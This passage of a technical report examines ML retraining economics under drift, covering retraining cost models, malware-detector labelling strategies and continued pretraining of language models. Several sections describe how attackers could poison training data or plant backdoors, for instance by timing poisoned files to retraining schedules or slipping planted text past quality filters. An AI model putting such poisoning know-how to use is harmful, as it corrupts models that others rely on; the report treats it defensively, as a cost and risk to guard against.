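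These differences disappeared when Dasari's classifier also learned from each example as it arrived. In 54 comparisons, no rule beat another rule, or beat never retraining, by a margin that mattered in practice. But the classifier received the correct label immediately after each prediction, which does not happen with malware.

Drift detectors tend to trigger retraining too often when it is expensive, because they test only whether something has changed, not whether the benefit of retraining justifies its price. Data can change a lot without retraining being much use. In Dasari's checks on a set of 590,000 card transactions, 190 of the 428 features had shifted by the middle of the data, yet the model's performance did not consistently fall. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, which made the error rate very unstable, and the drift detector ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms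 in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) measured the excess directly. For each dataset, they worked out the lowest-cost schedule in hindsight, then counted how often ADWIN and another detector, DDM, triggered retraining. The figures below are averages over a range of retraining costs.

| Dataset | Cheapest schedule | ADWIN | DDM |
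|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.4 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
| Forest cover | 19.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 |
| Flight delays | 25.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |

On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained eight times as often as the schedule with the lowest total cost. Its accuracy was about one percentage point higher, but its total cost was almost four times as high. The flight-delay data were an exception, with ADWIN retraining about as often as the lowest-cost schedule and DDM less than half as often.

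A drift trigger can also be economical if it has responses other than retraining. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that could also recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its output probabilities without retraining it. Counting each retraining as 5 units of cost and each recalibration as 1, the paper reports a total of 12 units over nine years, against 45 for rolling retraining. The model ranked cases slightly less well, with an AUC of 0.641 instead of 0.661 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

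### Putting errors and retraining on one scale

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turned the decision into a single cost to minimise. Suppose the company plans *T* periods ahead. It makes *N* predictions per period, each error costs *e*, and each retraining costs *c*. Let θ_t be 1 if it retrains in period *t* and 0 if it does not, and let *r*(*t*) be the period in which it trained the model now in use. If *p*(*i*,*t*) is the error rate in period *t* of a model trained in period *i*, the expected total cost is

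$$C(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(eN\,p(r(t),t) + c\,\theta_t\Big)$$

Dividing by *eN* leaves one number to describe the price of retraining:

$$\frac{C(\theta)}{eN} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(r(t),t) + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

Here α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. A company with more customers makes more predictions, so its α is lower and it can justify retraining more often.

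To minimise this cost, the company needs error rates for models it has not trained, on data that do not exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast these rates mainly from dates. The company uses past data to train a model for each period and records the model's error rate in later periods, which gave 21 error rates per dataset in the main experiments. A linear regression then predicts an error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them, and how far average feature values moved between the latest two batches. To forecast how a model trained in March will do in June, the company enters those dates.

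Each forecast is a probability distribution. The method adds up the forecast costs for the remaining periods, once with retraining now and once without, and applies the same rule to later decisions. It then chooses the option whose total cost has the lower 95th percentile, which guards against very expensive outcomes. The company refits the regression as new results come in.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's earlier method, CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm), instead estimates how stale the current model is from its errors on recent labelled examples, giving more weight to examples that resemble the inputs the model now has to classify. In their example, customers use a house-price model mostly for mansions, so retraining it will do them little good if only the prices of studio apartments change. CARA then subtracts the same estimate calculated on the model's training data, so that only the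 increase counts.

One version of CARA retrains when staleness passes a threshold, another when accumulated staleness does, and another at the fixed interval that would have minimized cost on past data. On flight delays, the fixed-interval version's cost was within 6% of the minimum. On electricity prices, it was 64% above the minimum, compared with 8% for the threshold version.

When the task becomes harder for every model, old or new, CARA's staleness estimate rises even though retraining would not help. Regol and colleagues avoid this by forecasting the new model's error rate as well as the old one's. Their method also keeps learning once the company is using it, whereas CARA's thresholds and intervals stay fixed.

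They tested both methods, along with several drift detectors, on five real datasets and two synthetic ones. The score was total cost over a range of α values, from the one where retraining is free to the one where the best possible schedule never retrains. Their method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. On wildlife photographs, their method scored 3.05, well below the next best method's 3.74, while the best possible schedule scored 2.50. On fake review detection, its lead was negligible, at 0.1293 against 0.1294. None of the datasets involved malware, and each test covered only eight periods.

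On the electricity data, the detector ADWIN retrained too often in one case and too rarely in another because it ignores the cost of retraining. It averaged 1.0 retrainings both when α was 0.9 and when α was 0.1, while the best schedule had none at 0.9 and averaged 5.6 at 0.1. Regol and colleagues' method averaged 0.1 retrainings at 0.9 and 2.5 at 0.1. An engineer can make a detector less sensitive, but can't know in advance which setting suits a given α.

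Both cost-based methods still need fresh labels in every period to measure errors, so they save much less on labelling than on training, testing and release.

### How many retrainings can pay for themselves

Regol and colleagues also derived a limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule. Let *L* be the most that one period's newer training data can change the error rate on any period's data. Then

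$$\text{retrainings} \le T - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

The proof bounds the saving from adding one more retraining to a plan that already has *r*. The new model replaces one at most *T* − *r* periods older, so it lowers the error rate by at most *L*(*T* − *r*), and it stays in use for at most *T* − *r* periods. The saving is therefore at most *L*(*T* − *r*)². Setting this equal to α and solving for *r* gives the limit.

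Suppose the company plans for 12 months, makes 10,000 predictions a month, loses 1 per error and pays 5,000 per retraining. Then α is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5. If *L* is 0.02, the limit is 12 − √25 = 7 retrainings. If careful vetting of the data doubles the cost of each retraining, α is 1 and the limit is 12 − √50, or about 4.9, which allows at most 4 retrainings. If drift were four times as fast (*L* = 0.08), the company could retrain at most 9 times without the vetting and 8 times with it.

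The true optimum can be far below the limit, because the proof assumes that a retraining can replace a very old model and still have many months left to help. Both cannot be true, since the model is very old only late in the year. The table shows the costs if the error rate rises by exactly 0.02 for each month of a model's age and the company spaces its retrainings as well as possible.

| Retrainings in the year | Cost of errors due to age | Total at 5,000 each | Total at 10,000 each |
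|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,600 | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| 1 | 7,200 | 12,200 | 17,200 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 14,400 | 24,400 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 18,000 | 33,000 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 36,000 | 71,000 |

The cheapest plan has one retraining, or none if vetting doubles the price. The limit is therefore useful for ruling out a schedule but not for choosing one. It also fails when a retraining costs almost nothing and the data keep drifting. Retraining in every one of the 12 months is then clearly the best plan, but the limit excludes it for any α above zero.

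### The missing cost of poisoned data

In this example, vetting only raises the cost of retraining, because the formula has no term for the risk of letting poisoned data in. The error rates don't capture that risk either, because a backdoor can leave them unchanged. Regol and colleagues count data cleaning as part of the cost of retraining and mention that releasing a new model carries risk, but they don't quantify that risk.

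The simplest place for the missing term is next to *c*. Let *v* be the amount the company spends on vetting each update, *q*(*v*) the chance that poison gets through anyway, and *H* the cost of the resulting harm. The total becomes

$$C(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(eN\,p(r(t),t) + \theta_t\,[\,c + v + q(v)H\,]\Big)$$

When a successful poisoning attack would cost 1,000,000, spending another 5,000 on vetting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack, *q*, by more than half a percentage point. *q* is hard to estimate, and it depends on how much of the data an attacker can supply.

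This version counts the harm once per poisoned update, which fits an attacker who breaks in as soon as the new model is released. If the harm continues for as long as the poisoned model is in use, it belongs in the monthly cost of errors instead. Retraining can then reduce the harm by replacing the poisoned model, provided the poison is no longer in the training window.

The retraining rule also affects *q*. Retraining by calendar lets an attacker know when to have poisoned files in place. Retraining when a drift detector goes off has no set dates, but an attacker may be able to trigger the detector by uploading enough unusual files.

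### Updating a language model without starting again

Training a large language model from scratch is so expensive that developers look for cheaper ways to update one. In continued pretraining, they train the existing model further on newer text. The main worry is that this can overwrite what the model learned from older text, a problem called forgetting. A common remedy is replay, or mixing some of the older text back in.

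In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of such updates using 114 Common Crawl snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot and then updated it on each later one in turn. The longer runs used 440 billion tokens, with 110 billion for the first snapshot and about 2.9 billion for each update. For comparison, they also trained seven models from scratch, roughly one for every two years of data. Together these used 1.16 trillion tokens and 2.6 times as much computing.

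The table shows average loss compared with a model trained from scratch on all the data up to July 2024. Lower is better. "Older" and "later" are relative to each model's latest training data.

| Method | Older months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new pages, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay, with smaller weight changes over the years | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
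| From scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Models trained only on new pages did best on the current month but forgot the most. Replay removed nearly all of the forgetting but made performance on new text slightly worse. When the updates also changed the weights less, the updated models did as well on older months as models trained from scratch and better on newer months, probably because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year behind.

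Updating saved computing for a developer who wanted a current model throughout the eleven years. Someone who needed only the July 2024 model could train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the long run of updates used. That model also scored slightly higher on a set of 22 general tests, with 50.6 against 50.1 for the best updated model.

Whether replay helps depends on the subject. Replay lowered the loss on mathematics questions and on the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. It raised the loss on Stack Overflow programming answers and on the documentation for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because many of the replayed pages are older than PyTorch. Using a single replay share for all subjects is therefore a compromise, like using a single training window for all news categories.

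In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (September 2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues continued training six existing open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages from snapshots made after each model's original data ended. They then asked the models questions generated from daily news. Scores on events after the original cutoff rose for five of the six models, by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier events also rose for five of the six, by an average of 0.027. Average accuracy on 13 general tests changed by no more than one percentage point for any model.

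Models also forgot a lot, which these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model corrected 25.3% of its answers but changed another 13.1% from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these changes are probably luck, since a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will often switch its answer after any further training.

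Öncel and colleagues found that, for two of the three models they compared, updating with 6 billion tokens of high-quality pages worked about as well as updating with 40 billion tokens of more mixed quality. They don't compare the compute this took with retraining from scratch, but the original training runs used 2 to 15 trillion tokens, so 6 billion more adds at most 0.3%. The models that gained most tended to have had less original training for their size, and the results may not carry over to much larger models.

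Öncel and colleagues did not deliberately add replay. They credit the lack of overall forgetting to the snapshots themselves, because 60–70% of the page addresses in a new snapshot had appeared in earlier ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also kept pages that recurred from month to month, and their models forgot a great deal without deliberate replay. However, Li and colleagues' updates covered eleven years and they measured loss on all kinds of web text, whereas Öncel and colleagues covered about 16 months and asked about news. When Öncel and colleagues split their data into three successive updates for one model, its score on older events barely changed, from 0.536 to 0.535, but three updates are too few to show what would happen after a hundred.

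Continued pretraining leaves much less new text to vet, but the developer also has to trust every earlier round of training, because the old weights carry over. Replay adds to what the developer must trust, because it trains the model on archived pages again. Öncel and colleagues also tested LoRA, which leaves the old weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With enough additional weights, it worked about as well as full training and saved memory, though it saved no time. A developer who finds a problem can remove the added weights and go back to the old model.

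### Alternatives to retraining

A developer can also leave a language model as it is and supply current documents whenever someone asks a question. With this approach, called retrieval, the developer can correct an outdated fact by adding a new document instead of retraining the model. The nearest equivalent for malware detection is a list of known malicious files. The company can add to the list at any time, but an exact match fails if the malware's author changes even one byte.

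Retrieval does not fully stop a model from going out of date. Öncel and colleagues cite a finding by Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) that accuracy on news questions falls as events become more recent, even when models can retrieve articles. Retrieval also shifts the need for trust to the document collection and the search system. A false page can affect answers as soon as the system indexes it, without a training round in which the developer could catch it first. But the harm is easier to undo than the harm from poisoned training data, because the developer can record which documents the model received and delete the false one.

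For a malware detector, the company can choose features that change slowly, so each model lasts longer. In Regol and colleagues' terms, this lowers *L*. In the example above, with a cost of 5,000 per retraining, lowering *L* from 0.02 to 0.005 would reduce the limit from 7 retrainings a year to 2. The company would also need fewer new labels.

Such features are hard to find. MaMaDroid groups Android's functions into broader families so that new functions will matter less, but its performance fell further than DREBIN's in Pendlebury and colleagues' tests on later apps. The company has to trust its own judgement that malware authors cannot easily change or imitate the features it has chosen. If that judgement is wrong, or if someone has planted a backdoor, the weakness lasts longer because the company replaces the model less often.

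Finally, the detector can decline to classify uncertain programs and pass them to human analysts. Barbero and colleagues built a system that rejects programs too unlike the training examples of the class the detector would assign. Passing these programs to analysts reduces the harm done by an ageing model, so the company can wait longer before retraining, but it has to pay for the analysts' time. Suppose a detector makes 500 errors on 10,000 programs, and 300 of them are among the 1,000 programs it is least sure about. If analysts classify those 1,000 correctly, the errors fall to 200. The company saves money if a review costs less than 30% as much as an error. As the model ages, analysts will usually have more uncertain programs to review, which reduces the savings from not retraining.

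The company then has to trust the analysts and the detector's measure of its own uncertainty. That measure can miss concept drift, as a label-free monitor can, and it can miss a backdoor, because the trigger may make the detector confident that a malicious program is harmless. An attacker could also fill the analysts' queue with strange but harmless files. The analysts' verdicts give the company new labels for the next update, but only for programs the detector declined to classify, so the company learns little from them about the errors the detector makes with confidence.

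## Labelling each new batch on a limited budget

Analysts can label programs reliably, but there are far too many new ones for them to review before every update. *CITADEL* puts the number of new Android malware samples at nearly 300,000 a month. If each took, say, ten minutes to label, a month's samples would take 50,000 analyst hours, or more than 300 people working full time. Labelling 200 would take about 33 hours. The real workload is larger, because analysts would also have to check harmless files to find the malicious ones.

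Estimates of how many files analysts can review rest on a 2016 study's figure of 80 a day. *CITADEL* treats this as the output of one analyst, in which case reviewing the new malware alone would take about 170 analysts. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the capacity of an average company, which could then review about 1,760 files a month, or 0.6% of the new malware.

### Choosing which files to label

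Active learning means using the current model to choose which examples people label. Each month, the company uses its detector to score each new file by how much its label is likely to improve the detector. Analysts label the highest-scoring files, say the top 200. The company adds these to the training set, retrains the detector, and uses it to score the next month's files.

The simplest scores measure uncertainty. If the detector gives a file a probability *p* of being malware, the file's margin is |2*p* − 1|, the gap between the probabilities of the two classes. A file at 0.55 has a margin of 0.10 and a file at 0.98 has one of 0.96, so analysts would label the first. Other common scores use the detector's confidence in its answer or the entropy of its probabilities, but with only two classes these rank files in the same order as the margin.

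An uncertainty score overlooks new malware that the detector confidently calls harmless. *CITADEL* therefore adds a measure of novelty, the distance between a file and the nearest labelled file, using the numbers that the neural network computes just before its answer. Its full score is

$$\text{score}(x) = (1-\hat{M}(x)) + \hat{D}(x) + (1-\hat{C}(x))$$

where *M* is the margin, *D* the distance and *C* the confidence, and the hats mean that each runs from 0 to 1 across the month's files. For two classes, *M* = 2*C* − 1, so the margin and the confidence are identical after this rescaling. The score is really twice the uncertainty plus the novelty. The strangest file of the month scores only 1 if the detector is completely sure of it, while a familiar file with a rescaled confidence of 0.4 scores 1.2.

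Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared eight ways of choosing which files to label. BADGE performed best overall. It favours files that would change the model in different ways. To find them, it multiplies each file's features by the model's uncertainty about that file (1 minus its confidence) and picks files whose results are far apart. This should avoid spending the budget on many near-copies of one hard-to-classify program.

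### What a few hundred labels can do

*CITADEL* tested its detector on four Android collections, training on the first year of each and then running the monthly loop. One comes from *LAMDA* (2025), which assembled about a million apps for studying drift. The table shows average monthly F1 in percent.

| Labels per month | APIGraph, 2012–2018 | Chen-AZ, 2019–2021 | LAMDA, 2013–2025 | MaMaDroid features, 2013–2025 |
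|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 59.4 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| 50 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 30.9 |
| 100 | 91.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 37.6 |
| 200 | 92.6 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 40.8 |
| 400 | 93.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 44.9 |
| 400, chosen at random | 79.9 | not tested | 36.1 | 27.8 |

On three of the collections, the first 50 labels a month brought more than half of the total gain. On LAMDA, 50 well-chosen labels did far better than 400 random ones.

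The detector missed 53% of the malware when it used MaMaDroid's features, even with 400 labels a month. The collection has only about 10,000 apps a year, so 400 labels a month cover nearly half of it. More labels would probably not have helped much, and the features may not separate newer malware from harmless apps.

One-off programs were also difficult, because a label helps most when other files resemble the labelled one. Of LAMDA's 46,355 malware samples from 2020, 24,791 were one-offs.

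The detector's lead over older methods is less certain. With 400 labels a month on LAMDA, the method from *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* scored only 43%, because it came to flag about 90% of harmless apps. Kamol and colleagues got 71% with the same method and number of labels on apps from 2018 to 2025, so the score evidently depends heavily on the data and set-up.

Minnei and colleagues measured how much better a detector would do if analysts labelled everything, which *CITADEL* does not show. They used 1.5 million Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, with monthly updates, and 137,500 Android apps from January 2020 to June 2022, with quarterly updates. The table gives F1 in percent for a random forest (a large set of decision trees) adjusted to flag 1% of harmless files by mistake.

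| Share of new files labelled | Windows, random choice | Windows, highest entropy | Windows, BADGE | Android, BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| 1% | 76.7 | 68.3 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| 2% | 81.4 | 71.4 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| 5% | 83.1 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| 10% | 86.5 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| All | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 86.1 |

Labelling a well-chosen 10% gave results within two points of labelling everything. The Android result may be slightly too high, because the paper gives 2017 to 2021 as the dates of its initial training apps, and unless that range is a misprint, it overlaps with the test period.

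Cutting labelling by 90% can still leave a lot of work. The remaining 10% is about 460 Android apps a month, but about 6,250 Windows programs a month, which would take analysts more than 1,000 hours at ten minutes each.

With only 1% of the Windows files labelled, choosing the most uncertain ones did eight points worse than choosing at random. Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small selection can be unrepresentative, with too many outliers or too many files of one class. In *CITADEL*'s tests on APIGraph, choosing by margin alone scored 92.3% and random choice 79.9%, but 400 labels covered between 8% and 17% of a month's apps in those tests. A company that labels 400 files out of 300,000 covers 0.13%, a smaller share than was tested in either study. At that scale, choosing files by uncertainty alone would be risky.

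### Letting the detector label files

Pseudo-labelling treats the model's own confident predictions as labels. If the detector is at least 95% sure that a file is harmless, the company adds the file to the training set as harmless, without anyone checking it. This can work when drift is slow, because most confident predictions about this month's files are still right, and training on them adapts the detector to the new data. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate. A fixed classifier eventually misclassifies most of the points, while one that retrains on its own predictions continues to separate the groups.

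When the detector is confident and wrong, it poisons its own training data, as DroidEvolver did. Suppose a new malware family imitates weather apps, and the detector is 96% sure that the family's first 500 samples are harmless. The company trains the next detector on them with that label. That detector is 99% sure that such files are harmless. It is now also more than 95% sure about variants that look less like weather apps, so these enter the training set as harmless too.

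Pseudo-labels can also distort the mix of classes. Alam and colleagues found that detectors were less confident about malware than about harmless apps, because the malware had drifted more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new files are malicious, and the 95% threshold admits 800 harmless files but only 20 malicious ones. Malware then makes up 10% of the incoming files but only 2.4% of the new training examples. A lower threshold for malware can correct the balance, but lets in more wrong labels.

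Minnei and colleagues found that updating a detector with pseudo-labels alone usually gave worse results than never retraining it. On the Windows data, the detector scored 66.3% without retraining. Adding pseudo-labels for 10% of each month's files lowered this to 60.3%, and adding them for 80% lowered it to 56.1%. Separate thresholds for the two classes did no better on these data. Combining pseudo-labels with analysts' labels gave clear gains only when analysts labelled less than about 2% of the files.

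Alam and colleagues developed a more complex version of the method. It adjusts a separate threshold for each class as the data change, adds slightly altered copies of the training files, and trains on blends of examples so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. They report that it outperformed competing methods on all five of their datasets, which cover Android, Windows and PDF files. However, it assumes that data change gradually, while *CITADEL* argues that malware often changes abruptly.

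*CITADEL* also trains its detector on pseudo-labels as well as analysts' labels. It copies each unlabelled file's feature list, flips about 1% of the entries, and keeps the detector's predicted label if its confidence is at least 95%. It then flips about 5% of the entries in another copy and trains the detector to give that copy the same label. If a malicious app has one familiar feature and one new one, some copies will lack the familiar feature, so the detector has to learn to recognise the new one.

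### Holding uncertain files back

Rejection can also supply labels if the company trains on analysts' verdicts about the files the detector left unclassified. McFadden and colleagues trained a detector to choose between "harmless", "malicious" and "reject" for each file. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour according to numerical rewards.

Let *R* be the reward for the classification it would otherwise have made. *R* is positive if that classification is right and negative if it is wrong, and it is about ten times as large for malware as for harmless files. Apart from a small fixed cost, the reward for rejecting is

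$$R_{reject} = \begin{cases} -10R & \text{if the classification would have been right} \\ -0.1R & \text{if it would have been wrong} \end{cases}$$

Since *R* is negative for a wrong answer, −0.1*R* is a small gain. For files of the same class and age, the penalty for a needless rejection is therefore 100 times the gain from a useful one.

The tests covered 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and 159,839 from 2021 to 2023, with the first year of each set used for training. The table shows F1 averaged over time, in percent, for a version that only classifies apps, while a separate rule picks the most uncertain ones each month to label or reject. This version uses the same features as DREBIN, the linear detector from the tests of decay.

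| Files handled per month | 2014–2018 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 400 rejected, no retraining | 62.7 | 74.9 |
| 400 labelled for retraining | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| 400 rejected and 400 labelled | 77.5 | 86.0 |

Rejection without retraining does not change the detector, so the score improves because it excludes the hardest files. With 400 labels and no rejection, the best conventional detector did 8.2 points better on the older apps and 1.8 points worse on the newer ones. McFadden and colleagues do not compare any of these results with labelling everything.

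When the detector retrained only on the files it chose to reject, it rejected between 3 and 947 a month, depending on the data, the features and the fixed cost. That range would make it hard for a company to plan its analysts' work. Rejecting too few files also left the detector with little to learn from. At about 3 files a month on the older apps, its F1 averaged 53.7%, below the 58.0% of the classification-only version with no updates. McFadden and colleagues therefore fixed the number of labels per month. If the detector rejects too few files, the most uncertain of the remaining files make up the difference.

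### Antivirus votes and label delay

The cheapest outside labels come from VirusTotal's antivirus engines. A common rule is to label a file malicious if at least a certain number of engines flag it. McFadden and colleagues used a threshold of four.

Antivirus engines change their verdicts as they are updated. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared scans taken six weeks apart for ten apps confirmed by hand to be malicious. The number of engines flagging the app stayed the same for only three of the ten, and for one of those three only because two engines had changed their verdicts in opposite directions. *Maat* (2020) found at least one changed verdict for almost 85% of the apps it compared on two dates.

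In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues rescanned 14,423 Windows files daily for over a year, starting the day the files first reached VirusTotal. Only about 9% of the files had no verdict changes from any of the 65 engines after day 50. The engines reversed more than half of all their verdict changes the next day.

Labels are much steadier when at least two engines must call a file malicious. During the study, 41.6% of files changed label at least once under a one-engine rule, compared with 3.1% under a two-engine rule. Yet of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 used the one-engine rule, and 104 took their labels from a single scan. A steady label can still be wrong, because malware that no engine ever recognises stays labelled "harmless".

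More careful checks take time too. Companies often run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, but sandboxes can't keep up with all the incoming files. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured what the delay costs. They divided a stream of Android apps into 250 batches of 500 and let a detector retrain whenever the drift detector DDM raised an alarm. Their measure, exposure, counts each malicious app once for every batch during which it remains undetected:

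$$\text{Exposure} = \sum_{\text{batches}}\ \sum_{\text{apps}} \text{missed}(\text{app},\text{batch})$$

An app missed for three batches adds 3 to the exposure total. Delaying the labels by even one batch raised exposure noticeably. A delay of 81 batches, about a third of the stream, raised it by 50%, and with longer delays the detector did no better than one that never retrained. These delays are in batches, so they don't translate directly into days. The measure also counts an undetected app as a threat even if nobody is distributing it any more, which makes long delays look worse.

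The earlier theory of drift gives a rough way to compare waiting with training now. Suppose the data drift by *D* per day and the company waits *w* days for better labels. The wait adds up to *wD* to the error bound, because every training example is *w* days older. Wrong labels add at most their share of the training set. If η₀ is the share of wrong labels now and η_w the share after the wait, then waiting improves the bound when

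$$\eta_0 - \eta_w > wD$$

At the drift of 0.001 per day in the earlier example, a 30-day wait is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 3% of the labels. Under the two-engine rule, only 3.1% of Zhu and colleagues' files changed label in 13 months, so a month's wait would hardly ever be worthwhile. Waiting might be worthwhile under the one-engine rule, but requiring a second engine is quicker. However, the calculation treats all errors alike, and the files that change label may well include much of the newest malware, which the company most needs to learn from.

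The company can also train now on provisional labels and correct them later. Botacin and Gomes used a second classifier to supply pseudo-labels until the true labels arrived. This offset a delay of 21 batches almost completely, but a delay of 71 only partly. If the company fine-tunes its model, correcting the archived labels may not remove the influence of the wrong ones.

*On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* studied real financial systems and found that delays in labelling data and releasing new models greatly affect how well retraining counters drift. A bank waiting to learn which recent payments were fraudulent faces the same choice between recent data with uncertain labels and older data with reliable ones.

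### What the savings cost in trust

Active learning still relies on analysts to label files, but the incoming files and the current detector determine which ones they see. This helps an attacker who hides a trigger in harmless programs. The detector is confident that these programs are harmless, so unless their features are unusual, they get low scores and no analyst looks at them. Rejection has the same weakness. The company could also have analysts check some files at random. It needs a random sample anyway to estimate its detection rate, because files chosen for being difficult are not representative. But if 1,000 of 300,000 files were planted, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 15% chance of including one, and the analyst might well label it harmless, correctly, because the program itself does no harm.

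No person checks pseudo-labels. *CITADEL* acknowledges that clean-label poisoning could gradually shift its detector's decisions. Its training method might help an attacker who combines a planted pattern with features the detector already associates with harmless apps. When random flips remove some of those features, the network has to rely more on what remains, including the planted pattern.

*CITADEL* tested random label errors, not deliberate poisoning. F1 on APIGraph fell from 93.5% to 87.8% when 20% of the labels were wrong. This is weak evidence of how the detector would handle poisoning, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas an attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction. F1 was still 70% with 90% of the labels flipped, although such labels should teach a model roughly the opposite of the truth. The detector was probably still getting some correct information,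 so the test may overstate how well it tolerates bad labels.

A company that labels files by antivirus votes relies on other companies' judgement instead of its own, and the votes are not independent. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts were strongly correlated, so four votes may provide little more information than one. Malware developers can also influence the votes by testing their files on VirusTotal and revising them.

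If the company records where each label came from, it can remove the labels from a source that proves unreliable. This is much harder with pseudo-labels. A pseudo-label from June depends on the model trained in May, and therefore on every label used to train that model. If the company discovers in September that some of those labels were wrong, it has to discard or recompute all the pseudo-labels it has added since.

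## Collecting fresh text for language models

Text for language models needs no labels, so the hard part for developers is getting pages and choosing which to use. Every snapshot of the web contains the new material that prompted the update, along with menus, advertising, spam and many copies of the same text.

### From a crawl to training text

A crawler is a program that downloads a page, finds the links on it and follows them to more pages. Common Crawl collected 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains between 6 and 19 November 2026 (*November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). About 35% of the addresses were new to its archive. The other 65% or so had appeared before, which is about the same overlap as Öncel and colleagues found.

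The next step, text extraction, removes code, menus and footers to leave the main text, and often there is little of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that 58% of Common Crawl's captures from January 2019 to August 2026 yielded at least 500 characters of main text. At that rate, the November snapshot has about 1.3 billion usable pages.

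The developer then removes duplicates. Comparing hashes finds exact copies, but many pages are near copies, such as a press release that a hundred sites print under different headlines. Comparing every pair among a billion pages would take far too long, so developers often use a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of a few words, turns each run into a number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. Let *s* be the number of runs that two pages share, divided by the number that appear in either. The chance that the two pages have the same smallest number is *s*. The software repeats this with many hash functions, sorts the results into *b* groups of *r* numbers, and treats two pages as near copies if all the numbers in at least one group match. The chance of that is

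$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With 14 groups of 8 numbers, the method catches 5% of pairs with *s* = 0.5, 77% of pairs with *s* = 0.75 and nearly all pairs with *s* = 0.9.

Simple rules remove pages that look abnormal, for example because the same line repeats dozens of times or hardly any sentences end with a full stop. A small classifier then identifies the language of each page, and the developer keeps the languages the model needs. Finally, a quality classifier scores the remaining text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes how the company Hugging Face built the classifier used for FineWeb-Edu. A large language model scored half a million pieces of text for educational value, and a model that needs much less compute learned to predict those scores and then scored hundreds of millions more pieces. FineWeb-Edu includes text that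 scores at least 3 out of 5.

Much of this carries over to the next snapshot. The developer can reuse the code for finding duplicates and the stored hashes of older pages, and a language classifier should last for years because languages change slowly. Extraction needs more attention because, after a site changes its layout, the old software may keep the cookie notice and drop the article. The format of the snapshots also changes. Until March 2025 Common Crawl cut off any page longer than 1 MiB, and it now allows 5 MiB, so some long documents that used to be cut off are now complete. Rules against spam, like malware detectors, go out of date because spammers learn what gets through.

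The quality classifier can also become outdated, since it learned from scores given to older pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb text scoring at least 3 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The pages may have improved, but the classifier may also be giving higher scores to fluent AI-written text. A developer could check by having people rate a random sample from each snapshot. Even an up-to-date classifier doesn't check whether a page is true, so well-written planted text can pass it.

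### What the text would cost to write, and what developers pay

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{words}}{30 \times 60} \times \$3.85$$

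At $2.14 per thousand words, the text would cost about $2.1 billion per trillion words. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, the estimated cost of the text is 10 to 1,000 times the estimated cost of training, which includes hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. The same estimates give a ratio above that range for DeepSeek-V3, at 6,000 times, and a ratio of 300 times for GPT-4.

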